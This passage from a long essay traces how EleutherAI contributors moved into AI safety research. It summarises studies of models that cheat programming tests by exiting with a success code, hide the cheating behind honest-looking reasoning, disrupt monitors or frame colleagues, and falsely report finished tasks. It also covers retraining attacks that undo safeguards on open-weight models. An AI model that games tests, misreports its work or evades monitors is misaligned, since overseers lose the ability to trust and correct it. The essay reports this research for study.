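which passes one half when p is only about 7 per cent. A model could therefore pass a group of tasks that it failed more than nine times in ten. That is a sensible standard for an early warning, since a system that can try again needs to succeed only once, but it doesn't mean the model was reliable. The models, from early 2025, were good at using cloud providers' websites and bad at faking identity documents. The institute expected later models to do better.

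The testers also had trouble telling whether a model was unable or unwilling to do a task. Some models reported that they had finished a task when they had done nothing. Others identified the setting as a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped the parts that looked unethical. In each case, the score understated what the model could do. Black had encountered a harmless version of this problem in the evaluations of GPT-NeoX-20B.

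That judgement is the main thing *RepliBench* shares with Black's earlier work. The tasks test finished models, so the team didn't have to train one. They built the tasks with Inspect, the institute's testing software, and needed to know about network security, cloud services and agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks. According to MATS, Black's work at EleutherAI and Conjecture had included programming agents as well as pretraining and evaluation, so some of that experience may have come from Conjecture.

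### Models that learn to cheat

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on programming exercises that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and then began to misbehave in situations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because it used Anthropic's private models and training environments. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom published a version with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

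They used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. The exercises had three loopholes, one of which let a model end its program with a success code before any test had run. In some runs, the team described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In others, the team first fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 invented articles and posts about the loopholes and did not mention the loopholes in the prompt.

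All four models learned to cheat under most settings when the loopholes were in the prompt. With the articles alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat but the GPT-OSS models did not. The team then tested the Olmo models for other kinds of misbehaviour. The figures below are percentages of misaligned answers in the runs that used the articles.

| Run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Published average |
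|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

The rates vary so much that the average is not very informative. In the first run, the model tried to frame a colleague 65 per cent of the time but rarely misbehaved on the general questions. The published averages also look too low. They equal the sum of the four rates divided by six, as if two tests the team had dropped were included with scores of zero. Dividing by four gives an average of 19.3 per cent for the first run. Even so, misalignment was much less consistent than in Anthropic's experiment. A control model trained on the same exercises without loopholes also became slightly more misaligned, which makes the 7-billion-parameter results harder to interpret.

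The team also varied a penalty on how far a model moves from its starting point, measured by the same KL divergence that Gao had used. With a higher penalty, models more often cheated while writing out reasoning about how to solve the problem honestly, which would make the cheating harder for a human reader to catch. The team had compared only a few runs and treated the finding as preliminary.

Black had been lead developer of GPT-NeoX-20B, but this project was designed to avoid pretraining. Golechha and colleagues chose Olmo 3 partly because its developers had published checkpoints from every stage of training, so the team could start from a pretrained model and add the later stages itself. EleutherAI had promoted open checkpoints with Pythia, and without them the team might have relied on Black's experience of pretraining. The team also released checkpoints of its cheating models for others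 to study.

Black's experience may have mattered more in the smaller decisions. The team found that Anthropic's tests counted some answers from weaker models as misaligned when the models were only confused, writing gibberish or saying that they had no goals. They replaced the graders with a stricter one. They also dropped a test that required the model to decode a simple cipher, because a model that could not decode the question could not give a misaligned answer. The team also worked around a fault in the software that connects GPUs, which was slowing training. Black would have recognised this problem from the two weeks spent getting GPT-NeoX-20B to run on InfiniBand.

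However, the team credits Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, with running most of the experiments and writing most of the code. If AI systems continue to take over such work, safety researchers will have less need to know how to write training code, and noticing that a test is measuring the wrong thing will become a relatively more important skill.

Black also shared first authorship with Satvik Golechha, and the team does not separate their contributions. The acknowledgements name Kyle O'Brien, one of Pythia's authors, and Evan Hubinger, who advised the team at the start of the project and had earlier commented on a draft of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. Four years later, Black still had useful contacts from his time at EleutherAI, although alignment is a small field and he might have met both men anyway.

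### Schoelkopf at Anthropic

Schoelkopf got more practice at pretraining at EleutherAI than Gao is known to have had, so if anyone took a skill from there to a large laboratory, she is a likely candidate. Her public work does not show whether she uses that skill for safety.

The 2025 paper by van der Wal and colleagues on repeated Pythia runs lists her at Anthropic, but she did the work while at EleutherAI, according to a footnote. She has no known publication about her work at Anthropic, and her role there is unknown. Companies often keep pretraining work secret, so the lack of papers isn't evidence for or against a safety role.

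### Could the laboratories have taught the same skills?

Gao had 15 co-authors on the three OpenAI papers. None of them is among the 27 people credited as authors on EleutherAI's model releases, though some may have used its public server. Several had the relevant skills before EleutherAI existed. Alec Radford, who advised on the autoencoders, was first author on the GPT-2 paper in 2019, and Schulman had developed the reinforcement-learning algorithm in 2017. A new employee could have learned to train large models from these highly experienced colleagues.

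People could also learn this at Anthropic, where a team of 22 trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features in 2024. That was more than twice as many as Gao's largest had, although only 12 million were alive. None of the 22 had worked on EleutherAI's releases either, so EleutherAI was not the only route to this kind of research.

The order of Gao's projects makes OpenAI's influence harder to rule out. His 2022 study came too soon after GPT-NeoX-20B for him to have learned everything he knew at OpenAI, but it needed almost none of the engineering he had done as a volunteer at EleutherAI. His later work on autoencoders and sparse models needed much more of it, but by then he had spent two to three years at OpenAI and could have learned it there.

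However, colleagues at OpenAI did not all end up with the same skills. Gao built the training system for the autoencoders, while Tom Dupré la Tour trained rival designs for comparison, Henk Tillman worked on explaining the features, and Jeff Wu managed the software for measuring them. If OpenAI taught everyone to train large networks, that would not explain why Gao got that job. He may have arrived better prepared, or he may have liked that kind of work, which would also explain why he joined a group of volunteers who did it.

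Black had led the development of a 20-billion-parameter model before he joined any of the laboratories, so they deserve less credit for his skill in pretraining. That skill also mattered less in his later work. None of the nine people who wrote *RepliBench* with him had worked on EleutherAI's releases, and neither had Golechha or Joseph Bloom. The institute had its own testing software and engineers, and Black could have learned to test agents there or at Conjecture. His years of evaluating language models probably helped him recognise misleading scores, but his colleagues could have learned to do this too.

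## Interpretability and safety research at EleutherAI and in universities

The researchers who stayed at EleutherAI mostly studied existing models. This takes far less engineering than training a new one, and few of these researchers had worked on the group's releases. *Deep Ignorance* was an exception because testing its central idea required pretraining several language models from scratch.

### The tuned lens

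A language model builds up its prediction in stages. Each token's list of activations, called its hidden state, passes through the layers in turn, and each layer adds an update:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ).

After the last layer, the output layer turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 nostalgebraist, who later worked on the tuned lens at EleutherAI, tried giving the output layer a hidden state from partway through, as if the remaining layers had nothing to add. This is the logit lens,

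LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ) W,

where W is the output layer's table of learned numbers. With GPT-2 it gave a series of guesses that gradually approached the final answer.

The logit lens worked badly on EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) show a passage where it produced no sensible predictions before layer 21 of the 2.7-billion-parameter version. On two other open models, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the input token.

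The logit lens can fail because it skips the later layers' updates, which do not average out to zero, so the output layer receives an input unlike those it had in training. It can also fail because layers store the same information in different ways. For example, if one layer marks text about Paris in the first number of the hidden state but the output layer depends on the third, the logit lens would miss that information.

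The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a separate affine map for each layer, which is a multiplication followed by an addition:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ).

The matrix Aₗ can move the mark for Paris from first place to third, and the list bₗ makes up for the average of the missing updates. To find them, the researchers leave the language model unchanged, run it on ordinary text and record its hidden states and final predictions. They then adjust Aₗ and bₗ to minimise

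KL(p ‖ qₗ),

where p is the model's final prediction and qₗ is the lens's prediction from layer l. They train the lens to match the model's own output and not the correct next token, because otherwise the maps might learn things about language that the model doesn't know. Training takes 250 steps, or about 65 million tokens. One machine with eight GPUs can produce the maps for a whole model in under an hour.

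On GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pythia models, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer and was much less biased towards particular tokens. To check that it relied on the same information as the model, the team found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens, erased each one and measured how much the model's output changed. In one layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the rank correlation between the directions' effects on the lens and on the model was 0.89.

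The team also tried using the lens to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a model's input to make it misbehave. They recorded how the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's predictions changed from layer to layer and flagged unusual patterns. On five of nine tasks, this separated normal prompts from altered ones almost perfectly. But a simpler method that used one middle layer did just as well on those five tasks and better on two others. The lens was clearly better on only one task.

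In another experiment, Pythia's checkpoints let the team find the training step after which the model's answer to each test question stopped changing. They compared this with the layer after which the fully trained model's prediction stopped changing. Questions whose answers settled later in training also tended to need more layers. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks reported, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66.

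Nora Belrose, whom EleutherAI had asked to finish the stalled project, became first author. Igor Ostrovsky was second author and Stella Biderman a co-author, and nostalgebraist is named in the acknowledgements. Belrose was also working with FAR AI, a non-profit that does alignment research, and the tuned lens code is stored under FAR AI's account.

Of the eight authors, only Biderman had worked on EleutherAI's model releases. The others needed to understand transformers and train small linear maps, which any good machine-learning student can learn to do without pretraining a model. The releases mattered because the logit lens's failure on GPT-Neo revealed the problem, and Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B gave the team models of many sizes on which to test a solution.

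### Erasing a concept

Belrose's next method, published with Biderman and others in *LEACE* (2023), removes a chosen concept from a model's activations. If a researcher removes grammatical gender, for example, and the model's predictions barely change, the model probably did not rely on it.

The method depends on a theorem. Suppose a linear classifier tries to tell from the activations x which class an example belongs to. It can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activations. A method that equalises the averages therefore defeats every linear classifier at once. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations:

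r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For example, a dataset might have equally many masculine and feminine words, with activations that already vary equally in all directions. If the two groups' averages differ in only one number, 0.5 for masculine words and −0.5 for feminine words, LEACE sets that number to zero for every word and leaves the others unchanged.

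The formula needs no trial-and-error training. To erase a concept from a whole language model, the researchers applied the formula to each layer in turn. They used this method to measure how much models rely on parts of speech.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the averages over all the data. Two groups can have equal averages overall but different averages among, say, patients with the same diagnosis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main method of erasing a concept everywhere, studies such leaks. It also points out that a linear score can still rank members of one group above those of the other after the groups' averages are equal.

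Researchers at EleutherAI, Bar-Ilan University, ETH Zürich and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton wrote LEACE. The paper's advance was a proof, and skill at running GPU clusters would have been little help in finding it.

### A paper with a disputed home

EleutherAI's work on sparse autoencoders grew partly out of a 2022 report of early results by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture. The report prompted Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues to try the method on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). One training run took less than an hour on a single GPU.

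The team used a procedure from OpenAI to test whether the features were interpretable. GPT-4 read passages on which a feature was active and described what they had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

The features scored better on average than single units or the directions found by standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in early layers but nearly gone in the last one. Individual scores were modest. The first five features in one layer ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, and the feature for "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19.

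Some features were very clear. One responded almost only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write the "s" that follows in words such as "let's". The team also gave the larger model a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone. They then replaced some of the model's features with those from a version of the sentence that named Vanessa instead of Bob. They needed to replace fewer features than statistical components to make the model's prediction match the one for the Vanessa version.

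The autoencoder also lost information. When the team replaced one layer's activations in the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstructions, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, an increase of about 0.47 in the model's loss. Gao's later work at OpenAI on much larger autoencoders addressed the same problem.

The dispute over credit began when Biderman described a grant online. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had recommended $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability work. She said she and Belrose had talked to the funder about their recent work, and listed this paper and the tuned lens. A reader was surprised because they thought people at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had done most of the work on the paper and EleutherAI had only provided computing.

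Biderman answered that Hoagy Cunningham had opened a thread about the project on EleutherAI's server in June 2023 and that the work had moved there. Three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as an affiliation, which it offers to any volunteer whose work it helps organise. The reader accepted that this was worth mentioning.

The paper supports parts of both accounts. Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs, who shared first authorship, listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, and only Sharkey listed Apollo. But Cunningham also listed MATS, the safety training programme, and said it had helped a great deal. Grants from elsewhere supported Riggs and the fifth author, Robert Huben. EleutherAI supplied a place to work, GPUs donated by CoreWeave, the Pythia models and the Pile.

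EleutherAI still defines its output loosely. It says its research has resulted in more than 200 papers, and that its server does not strongly distinguish employees from volunteers and outside collaborators. An EleutherAI affiliation can therefore mean a salaried job or a few months of taking part in a channel on the server, and it doesn't show where someone learned to do the research.

None of the five authors had worked on the GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B or Pythia releases. Riggs had also worked on the tuned lens, under the name Logan Smith. Cunningham later co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, according to Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, a list of interpretability research. His co-authors included Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. His career shows that people could move from EleutherAI's server into safety research without training its language models, although he did need models that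 others had trained.

### After sparse autoencoders

Belrose now leads an interpretability team with David Johnston and Gonçalo Paulo. By 2025 they had begun to favour transcoders over sparse autoencoders. Both tools use only a few active features, but a transcoder predicts the output of one part of the model from that part's input, rather than reconstructing the activations it receives. Its features can therefore describe what that part does, as well as what information is present.

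Paulo, Belrose and Stepan Shabalin published *Transcoders beat sparse autoencoders for interpretability* in 2025. Researchers are still trying to improve sparse autoencoders, the older tool. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), for example, cites the transcoder paper.

The team publishes much of its work as software. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, lists EleutherAI programs that train autoencoders and transcoders, describe features automatically, erase concepts and trace a model's behaviour to its training data. Making these programs run on large models takes the kind of engineering skill that GPT-NeoX required, but Belrose, Johnston and Paulo did not learn it by working on the four releases.

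### University researchers

The tuned lens paper also had authors at the University of Toronto, Boston University and the University of California, Berkeley. Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley had found that a model given wrong examples may reach a better answer in its middle layers than in its last one. The logit lens was too unreliable to test this on GPT-Neo or BLOOM, but with EleutherAI's tuned lens the team found the same pattern in those models.

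Oskar van der Wal is the clearest example of an academic who moved closer to model building. He helped with Pythia's bias tests while at the University of Amsterdam, then began PolyPythias as an EleutherAI intern. Leading that project, which included 45 new pretraining runs, may have taught him a good deal about training, but he may not have carried out the runs himself.

Other academics used EleutherAI's models without joining it. David Bau, who had studied how GPT-J stores facts, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a long survey of unsolved problems, with Biderman, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, Stephen Casper of MIT and others. By then EleutherAI was an ordinary participant in the field, alongside universities and companies with their own expertise.

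### Deep Ignorance: keeping knowledge out of a model

Casper worked with EleutherAI on a safety problem that is especially serious for open models. Most safeguards work by training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or by screening what users send to it. EleutherAI argues that these safeguards can plausibly work only when the developer controls access to the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the screening and train away the refusals, often in a few hundred steps.

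EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study with the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien led the data filtering and pretraining. Casper, then at the institute, led the comparison with other safeguards and the attempts to defeat them.

The researchers wanted to remove text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. There were 410 million documents, too many for people to read, so they built a filter with two stages. The first stage checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers, and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them. This check took little compute and cleared nearly 92 per cent of the documents.

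A small neural network then classified the documents the word list had caught by their meaning, so that harmless ones could be kept. The researchers could also skip this stage and discard everything the word list had caught, which removed more of the useful biology but let through less of the dangerous text. Even when they used both stages throughout, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

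They then trained models on filtered and unfiltered text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as the Pythia model of that size. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more question-and-answer examples. Filtering left less text, so they repeated some of it to train every model on the same number of tokens.

Each run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs. It needed about 2.3 × 10²² operations by the simple formula C = 6PD, 40 per cent as many as GPT-NeoX-20B needed over 76 days. The researchers measured a multiplier of 8.3 instead of 6, mainly because they too discarded activations and recomputed them. The contract for all the pretraining was $476,000.

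### Measuring what a model does not know

The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless but cover subjects close to dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer turned out to give a score of 46 per cent, so a filtered model might do well without any knowledge of the subjects.

To address this, O'Brien made two stricter versions of the test. For the first, he dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. The evaluation harness scores each full answer separately, much as in the MMLU tests that had surprised EleutherAI in 2022.

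The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on the first three tests. LAMBADA, the last-word test, has no such baseline.

| Filter for web pages | Filter for final 50 billion tokens | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
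| Word list | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 51.8 |
| Both stages | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 48.9 |

Every filtered model scored within two points of guessing when the harness scored answers separately, but 9 to 12 points above guessing when the options were shown. With the options shown, filtering had removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. The remaining advantage may come from clues in the options or from general biology knowledge, which the researchers wanted to keep.

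General ability barely declined. The small differences between filters are hard to interpret because the table has one model for each combination, and PolyPythias showed that scores can vary with the seed. The seven-point spread on LAMBADA, which has nothing to do with biology, is another reason for some caution.

### Trying to put the knowledge back

In the more important test, the team tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on scientific papers about the excluded subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards.

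One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its activations. It performed about as well as filtering until someone altered the model. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. This fits the idea that circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas filtering keeps the model from learning it.

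O'Brien, Casper and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps a large number, because someone who can run a hundred could probably run many more. They think collecting good training text would be harder, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much text a determined attacker would need.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a fact it never learned when a user or a search tool supplies it. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods worked better together. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

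In one failed experiment, the team tried to make the filtered models even harder to misuse by teaching them false biology. They had another language model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors, but training on these versions often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that so much biological language, even when false, helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

Filtering may also work only for facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) worked on harmful text more broadly, and some models trained on filtered data became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and Casper's team suggested that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in few documents, but not a general tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from almost any text. This is still a hypothesis, because they tested only one field of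 knowledge and models of one size that had not been trained as assistants.

### How far the skill carried over

*Deep Ignorance* is better evidence that model-building skill is useful in safety research than any of the interpretability papers. The researchers needed two models that differed in little but their training text. No such pair existed, so they had to train the models themselves. They used GPT-NeoX's training library and tokeniser, Pythia's design, and the evaluation harness. Three of the ten authors, O'Brien, Biderman and Quentin Anthony, had worked on Pythia. Biderman, who had the original idea, had directed enough training runs to judge whether the experiment was feasible.

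Individuals' roles matched their earlier experience less closely. O'Brien led the pretraining, but on Pythia he had only run tests. His work on the WMDP questions follows directly from that experience, but he must have learned to run a training project later or on the job. Anthony had spent years on the training code, yet the paper credits him only with support, along with four others. EleutherAI had kept the expertise in its software and in a few experienced people, so O'Brien could draw on it without having built GPT-NeoX-20B.

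The project also benefited from funding and paid help. The company Prime Intellect handled faults in the rented cluster. The GPT-NeoX-20B volunteers had lost weeks to similar problems. CoreWeave donated the GPUs the team used to develop the filter, and the Cambridge ERA fellowship paid part of O'Brien's support.

People could also do such research outside EleutherAI. The *Safety Pretraining* group, led from Carnegie Mellon University, trained its own models with 1.7 billion parameters, according to Maini and colleagues' project page. Only one member of the group was also at a company that specialises in training data. The group's models were about a quarter the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, so EleutherAI's experience may have made a larger experiment easier, but a university group could clearly learn to pretrain models for safety research.

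O'Brien has continued in this direction at Geodesic Research. He has remarked online that the literature on making models more capable already covers reusing old training data in later training, and that he sympathises with people who have missed it. Knowing that literature is another advantage someone from a model-building group might bring to safety work.

He and Casper later wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) with researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and FAR AI. EleutherAI now runs the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR AI as one of its programmes for the wider community.

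Researchers who take up this work will have to test whether the safeguards last. A funding proposal on the website Manifund, *exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, cites 2026 research in which good behaviour learned in pretraining could fade during later training. That research concerns how models behave rather than what they know, but developers using either kind of safeguard would need to test it again after turning the model into an assistant.

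## Comparisons: would these researchers have reached safety work anyway?

Nobody can know what Leo Gao, Sid Black and EleutherAI's other contributors would have done without it. But the careers of three other groups give some idea: people who built large open models elsewhere, people who studied EleutherAI's models without having trained them, and people who learned safety research on a course.

### Builders with other concerns

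BigScience, the project through which Stella Biderman met Hailey Schoelkopf, is the closest comparison. It began in January 2021, ran for about a year and a half on a French public supercomputer, and produced BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. Its 10 proposed working groups grew to 30, on subjects from engineering to law (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, *BigScience*, 2022). More than 1,200 people registered (*BLOOM*, 2022).

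Most of them had nothing to do with the training run. A fairer comparison is with the 19 authors from the Architecture & Scaling Group. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for the design that would best use BigScience's computing budget. That budget was nearly six times what the main GPT-NeoX-20B run used, so their engineering was at least as demanding as EleutherAI's.

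BigScience's members thought hard about harm, but mostly not about alignment. They wrote an ethical charter, studied bias and data ownership, and released BLOOM under a licence that restricts harmful uses. LAION, a volunteer group best known for its huge datasets of captioned images, released a detector for sexual and other unsuitable pictures. Phang and colleagues wrote that both groups had "little to no focus" on technical alignment or the risk of human extinction. As members of EleutherAI explaining what set it apart, they had a reason to stress the difference, but BigScience's account of its own values doesn't contradict them.

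If BigScience's engineers rarely moved into safety, skill at building models would not be enough to explain the EleutherAI careers. But prior interest could produce the whole difference between the two groups. If a is the share of members who were already worried about AI, w the share of worried people who take safety jobs, and u the share of everyone else who does, then

share in safety = aw + (1 − a)u.

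Suppose that, whatever they build, 60 per cent of people already worried about AI risk go into safety work, as do 5 per cent of everyone else. A group in which 40 per cent were already worried would then send 27 per cent of its members into safety, compared with about 8 per cent for a group in which 5 per cent were worried. The groups would differ this much even though nothing their members learned there changed their careers.

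There is little evidence about where BigScience's engineers went. Teven Le Scao, first author of the design study, is a research scientist at Mistral AI, a French company that builds language models, according to *Teven Le Scao*, an entry in the LLMpeople directory. The directory's page on *Mixtral of Experts* also lists Lucile Saulnier, another of the 19, at Mistral. If BigScience's engineers went into safety at the same rate as the EleutherAI authors whose work is known, there would be a 48 per cent chance that neither of two people picked at random had done so. These two were not picked at random, because the directory covers people who appear on reports about new models, so it would miss someone who had left to work on safety at a small non-profit.

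The two groups also overlapped. Biderman, Jason Phang and Lintang Sutawika, all among the 19, worked on EleutherAI's releases. Niklas Muennighoff, another of the 19, co-wrote the evaluation harness. Victor Sanh commented on a draft of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, which appeared in the proceedings of a BigScience workshop. If Schoelkopf's job at Anthropic is in safety, both projects could deserve some of the credit.

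LAION is a weaker comparison because collecting and filtering images is quite different from training a language model, and there is no count of its members' later careers to compare with EleutherAI's. The evidence from both groups fits the idea that interest in alignment mattered more than engineering, but it hardly tests it. Tracing the other members of the Architecture & Scaling Group would be a better test and would take fairly little work. If nine people picked at random from the group had known jobs and none worked in safety, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance.

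### People who used the models without training them

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov looked for where a language model stores a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They gave the model the start of a sentence about the tower and recorded its activations. Then they added random noise to the numbers representing the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and restored the original activations one at a time. An activation that brought the answer back on its own probably carried the fact. The activations with the largest effect were in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

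They also devised a way to change a fact, called ROME. It treats a table of weights W as a memory that returns a value v when given a key k. To make the key k* return a new value v*, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where C describes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, and the C⁻¹ terms keep the change to other common keys small. With one such edit, the researchers could make a model continue sentences as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. They tested the method on GPT-J and on a version of GPT-2.

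Peter Hase and others later found that the layers identified by the first method were often not the best ones to edit, so the two halves of the work were less closely connected than they first seemed. The work still had a large influence on interpretability. The researchers needed GPT-J's weights, linear algebra and a good idea for an experiment, but did not have to pretrain a model.

One of them may have had some EleutherAI experience, however. In Phang and colleagues' reference list, the GPT-NeoX training library has 16 authors, including an A. Andonian, who is probably the same person. Another is a K. Parker, probably the Kip Parker who later co-wrote Conjecture's polytope paper. Neither appears on the author lists of the four model releases, so counting only those lists may miss people who worked on the training code and went on to study models' internals.

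Neel Nanda had learned interpretability at Anthropic, where he co-wrote a 2021 paper on how small transformers work. After he left, he found the publicly available tools frustrating and wrote TransformerLens, a program for reading and changing the activations of open models, including EleutherAI's. He also trained small models of his own. In one project, he and his colleagues trained a one-layer network to add two numbers a and b modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. They found that it had learned to use trigonometry. It scored each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

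cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for a few whole numbers k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Nanda later led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

People can do important interpretability research without having helped to train a model the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. But Meng's team had the support of university laboratories, and Nanda had worked with some of the field's leading researchers. Many of EleutherAI's volunteers had neither advantage. Without EleutherAI, people like Laurence Golding and Eric Hallahan might not have done any research at all, whereas someone like Nanda could still have done it.

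### A programme that teaches safety research

MATS, which several EleutherAI contributors have taken part in or advised, pays people to do safety research under an experienced mentor. Its latest call for applicants, for autumn 2026, offered ten weeks in Berkeley or London, with a $5,000 monthly stipend and another $8,000 a month for computing. EleutherAI's early volunteers were unpaid, and most had no assigned mentor.

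When it advertised its summer 2026 programme, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years. It said that about 80 per cent of alumni were working directly on AI safety or security and about 10 per cent had co-founded a start-up in the field. An earlier advertisement gave the same percentages, but only for people who had finished before 2025. The later one omitted this condition, so it is unclear whether the percentages cover more recent fellows.

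An outside count had a similar result. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and estimated that about 80 per cent were still in AI safety. He had no formal definition of a safety job and made the judgements quickly, partly with AI tools. He also could not include alumni who don't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may be less likely to mention it.

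About 80 per cent is far above the share for EleutherAI's authors, even if everyone whose job is unknown worked in safety. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because people apply to MATS to work on safety, while people joined EleutherAI to reproduce GPT-3, make images or talk. MATS is also very selective, and made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme. In practice, applicants need to have produced some research already, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS.

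MATS based half of an applicant's score for laboratory-style research on research skills, 35 per cent on technical ability and 15 per cent on soft skills. Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical part, or 17.5 per cent of the total. Experience with training runs would have helped an applicant, but previous research counted for much more.

MATS has also asked its alumni what helped them, and their answers bear directly on the four explanations for the EleutherAI careers. In a survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents, MATS alumni named these benefits:

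| Benefit | Times named |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

According to the unsigned analysis that published these numbers, connections and résumés mattered most. That holds only if the answers about résumés, connections and references are combined (75 mentions), because skill was the most common single answer (32). A mentor's reference is also partly evidence of skill, since the mentor has watched the person work. The alumni chose whether to respond, and the successful ones were probably more willing to. Still, this is a better record than EleutherAI has, because everyone surveyed was asked about the same possible benefits.

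The other figures in that analysis are less trustworthy. In one group of 18 alumni, 94 per cent are listed as being at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent at the leading AI companies. Both figures can't be right, because only some of these people could count in both categories.

In *Impact Analyst*, a September 2026 job advertisement, MATS called its understanding of its own impact "more qualitative than it should be". It wanted someone to estimate what fellows would have done without the program, not just count where they ended up. MATS's new scoring system offers one way to do this, by comparing applicants just above the main cutoff with those just below it. About 600 applicants passed, so the two groups should be very similar. If those above the cutoff later did much more safety research, the opportunity to advance would probably be the reason. The first results are years away. EleutherAI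 cannot make this comparison for its early volunteers, because they never applied.

### What members said before the models existed

Connor Leahy was thinking about AI safety before EleutherAI existed. In 2019, when he dropped his plan to release a copy of GPT-2, he wrote that the field needed shared safety norms before someone built a truly dangerous system. He may not have been planning a career in alignment by then.

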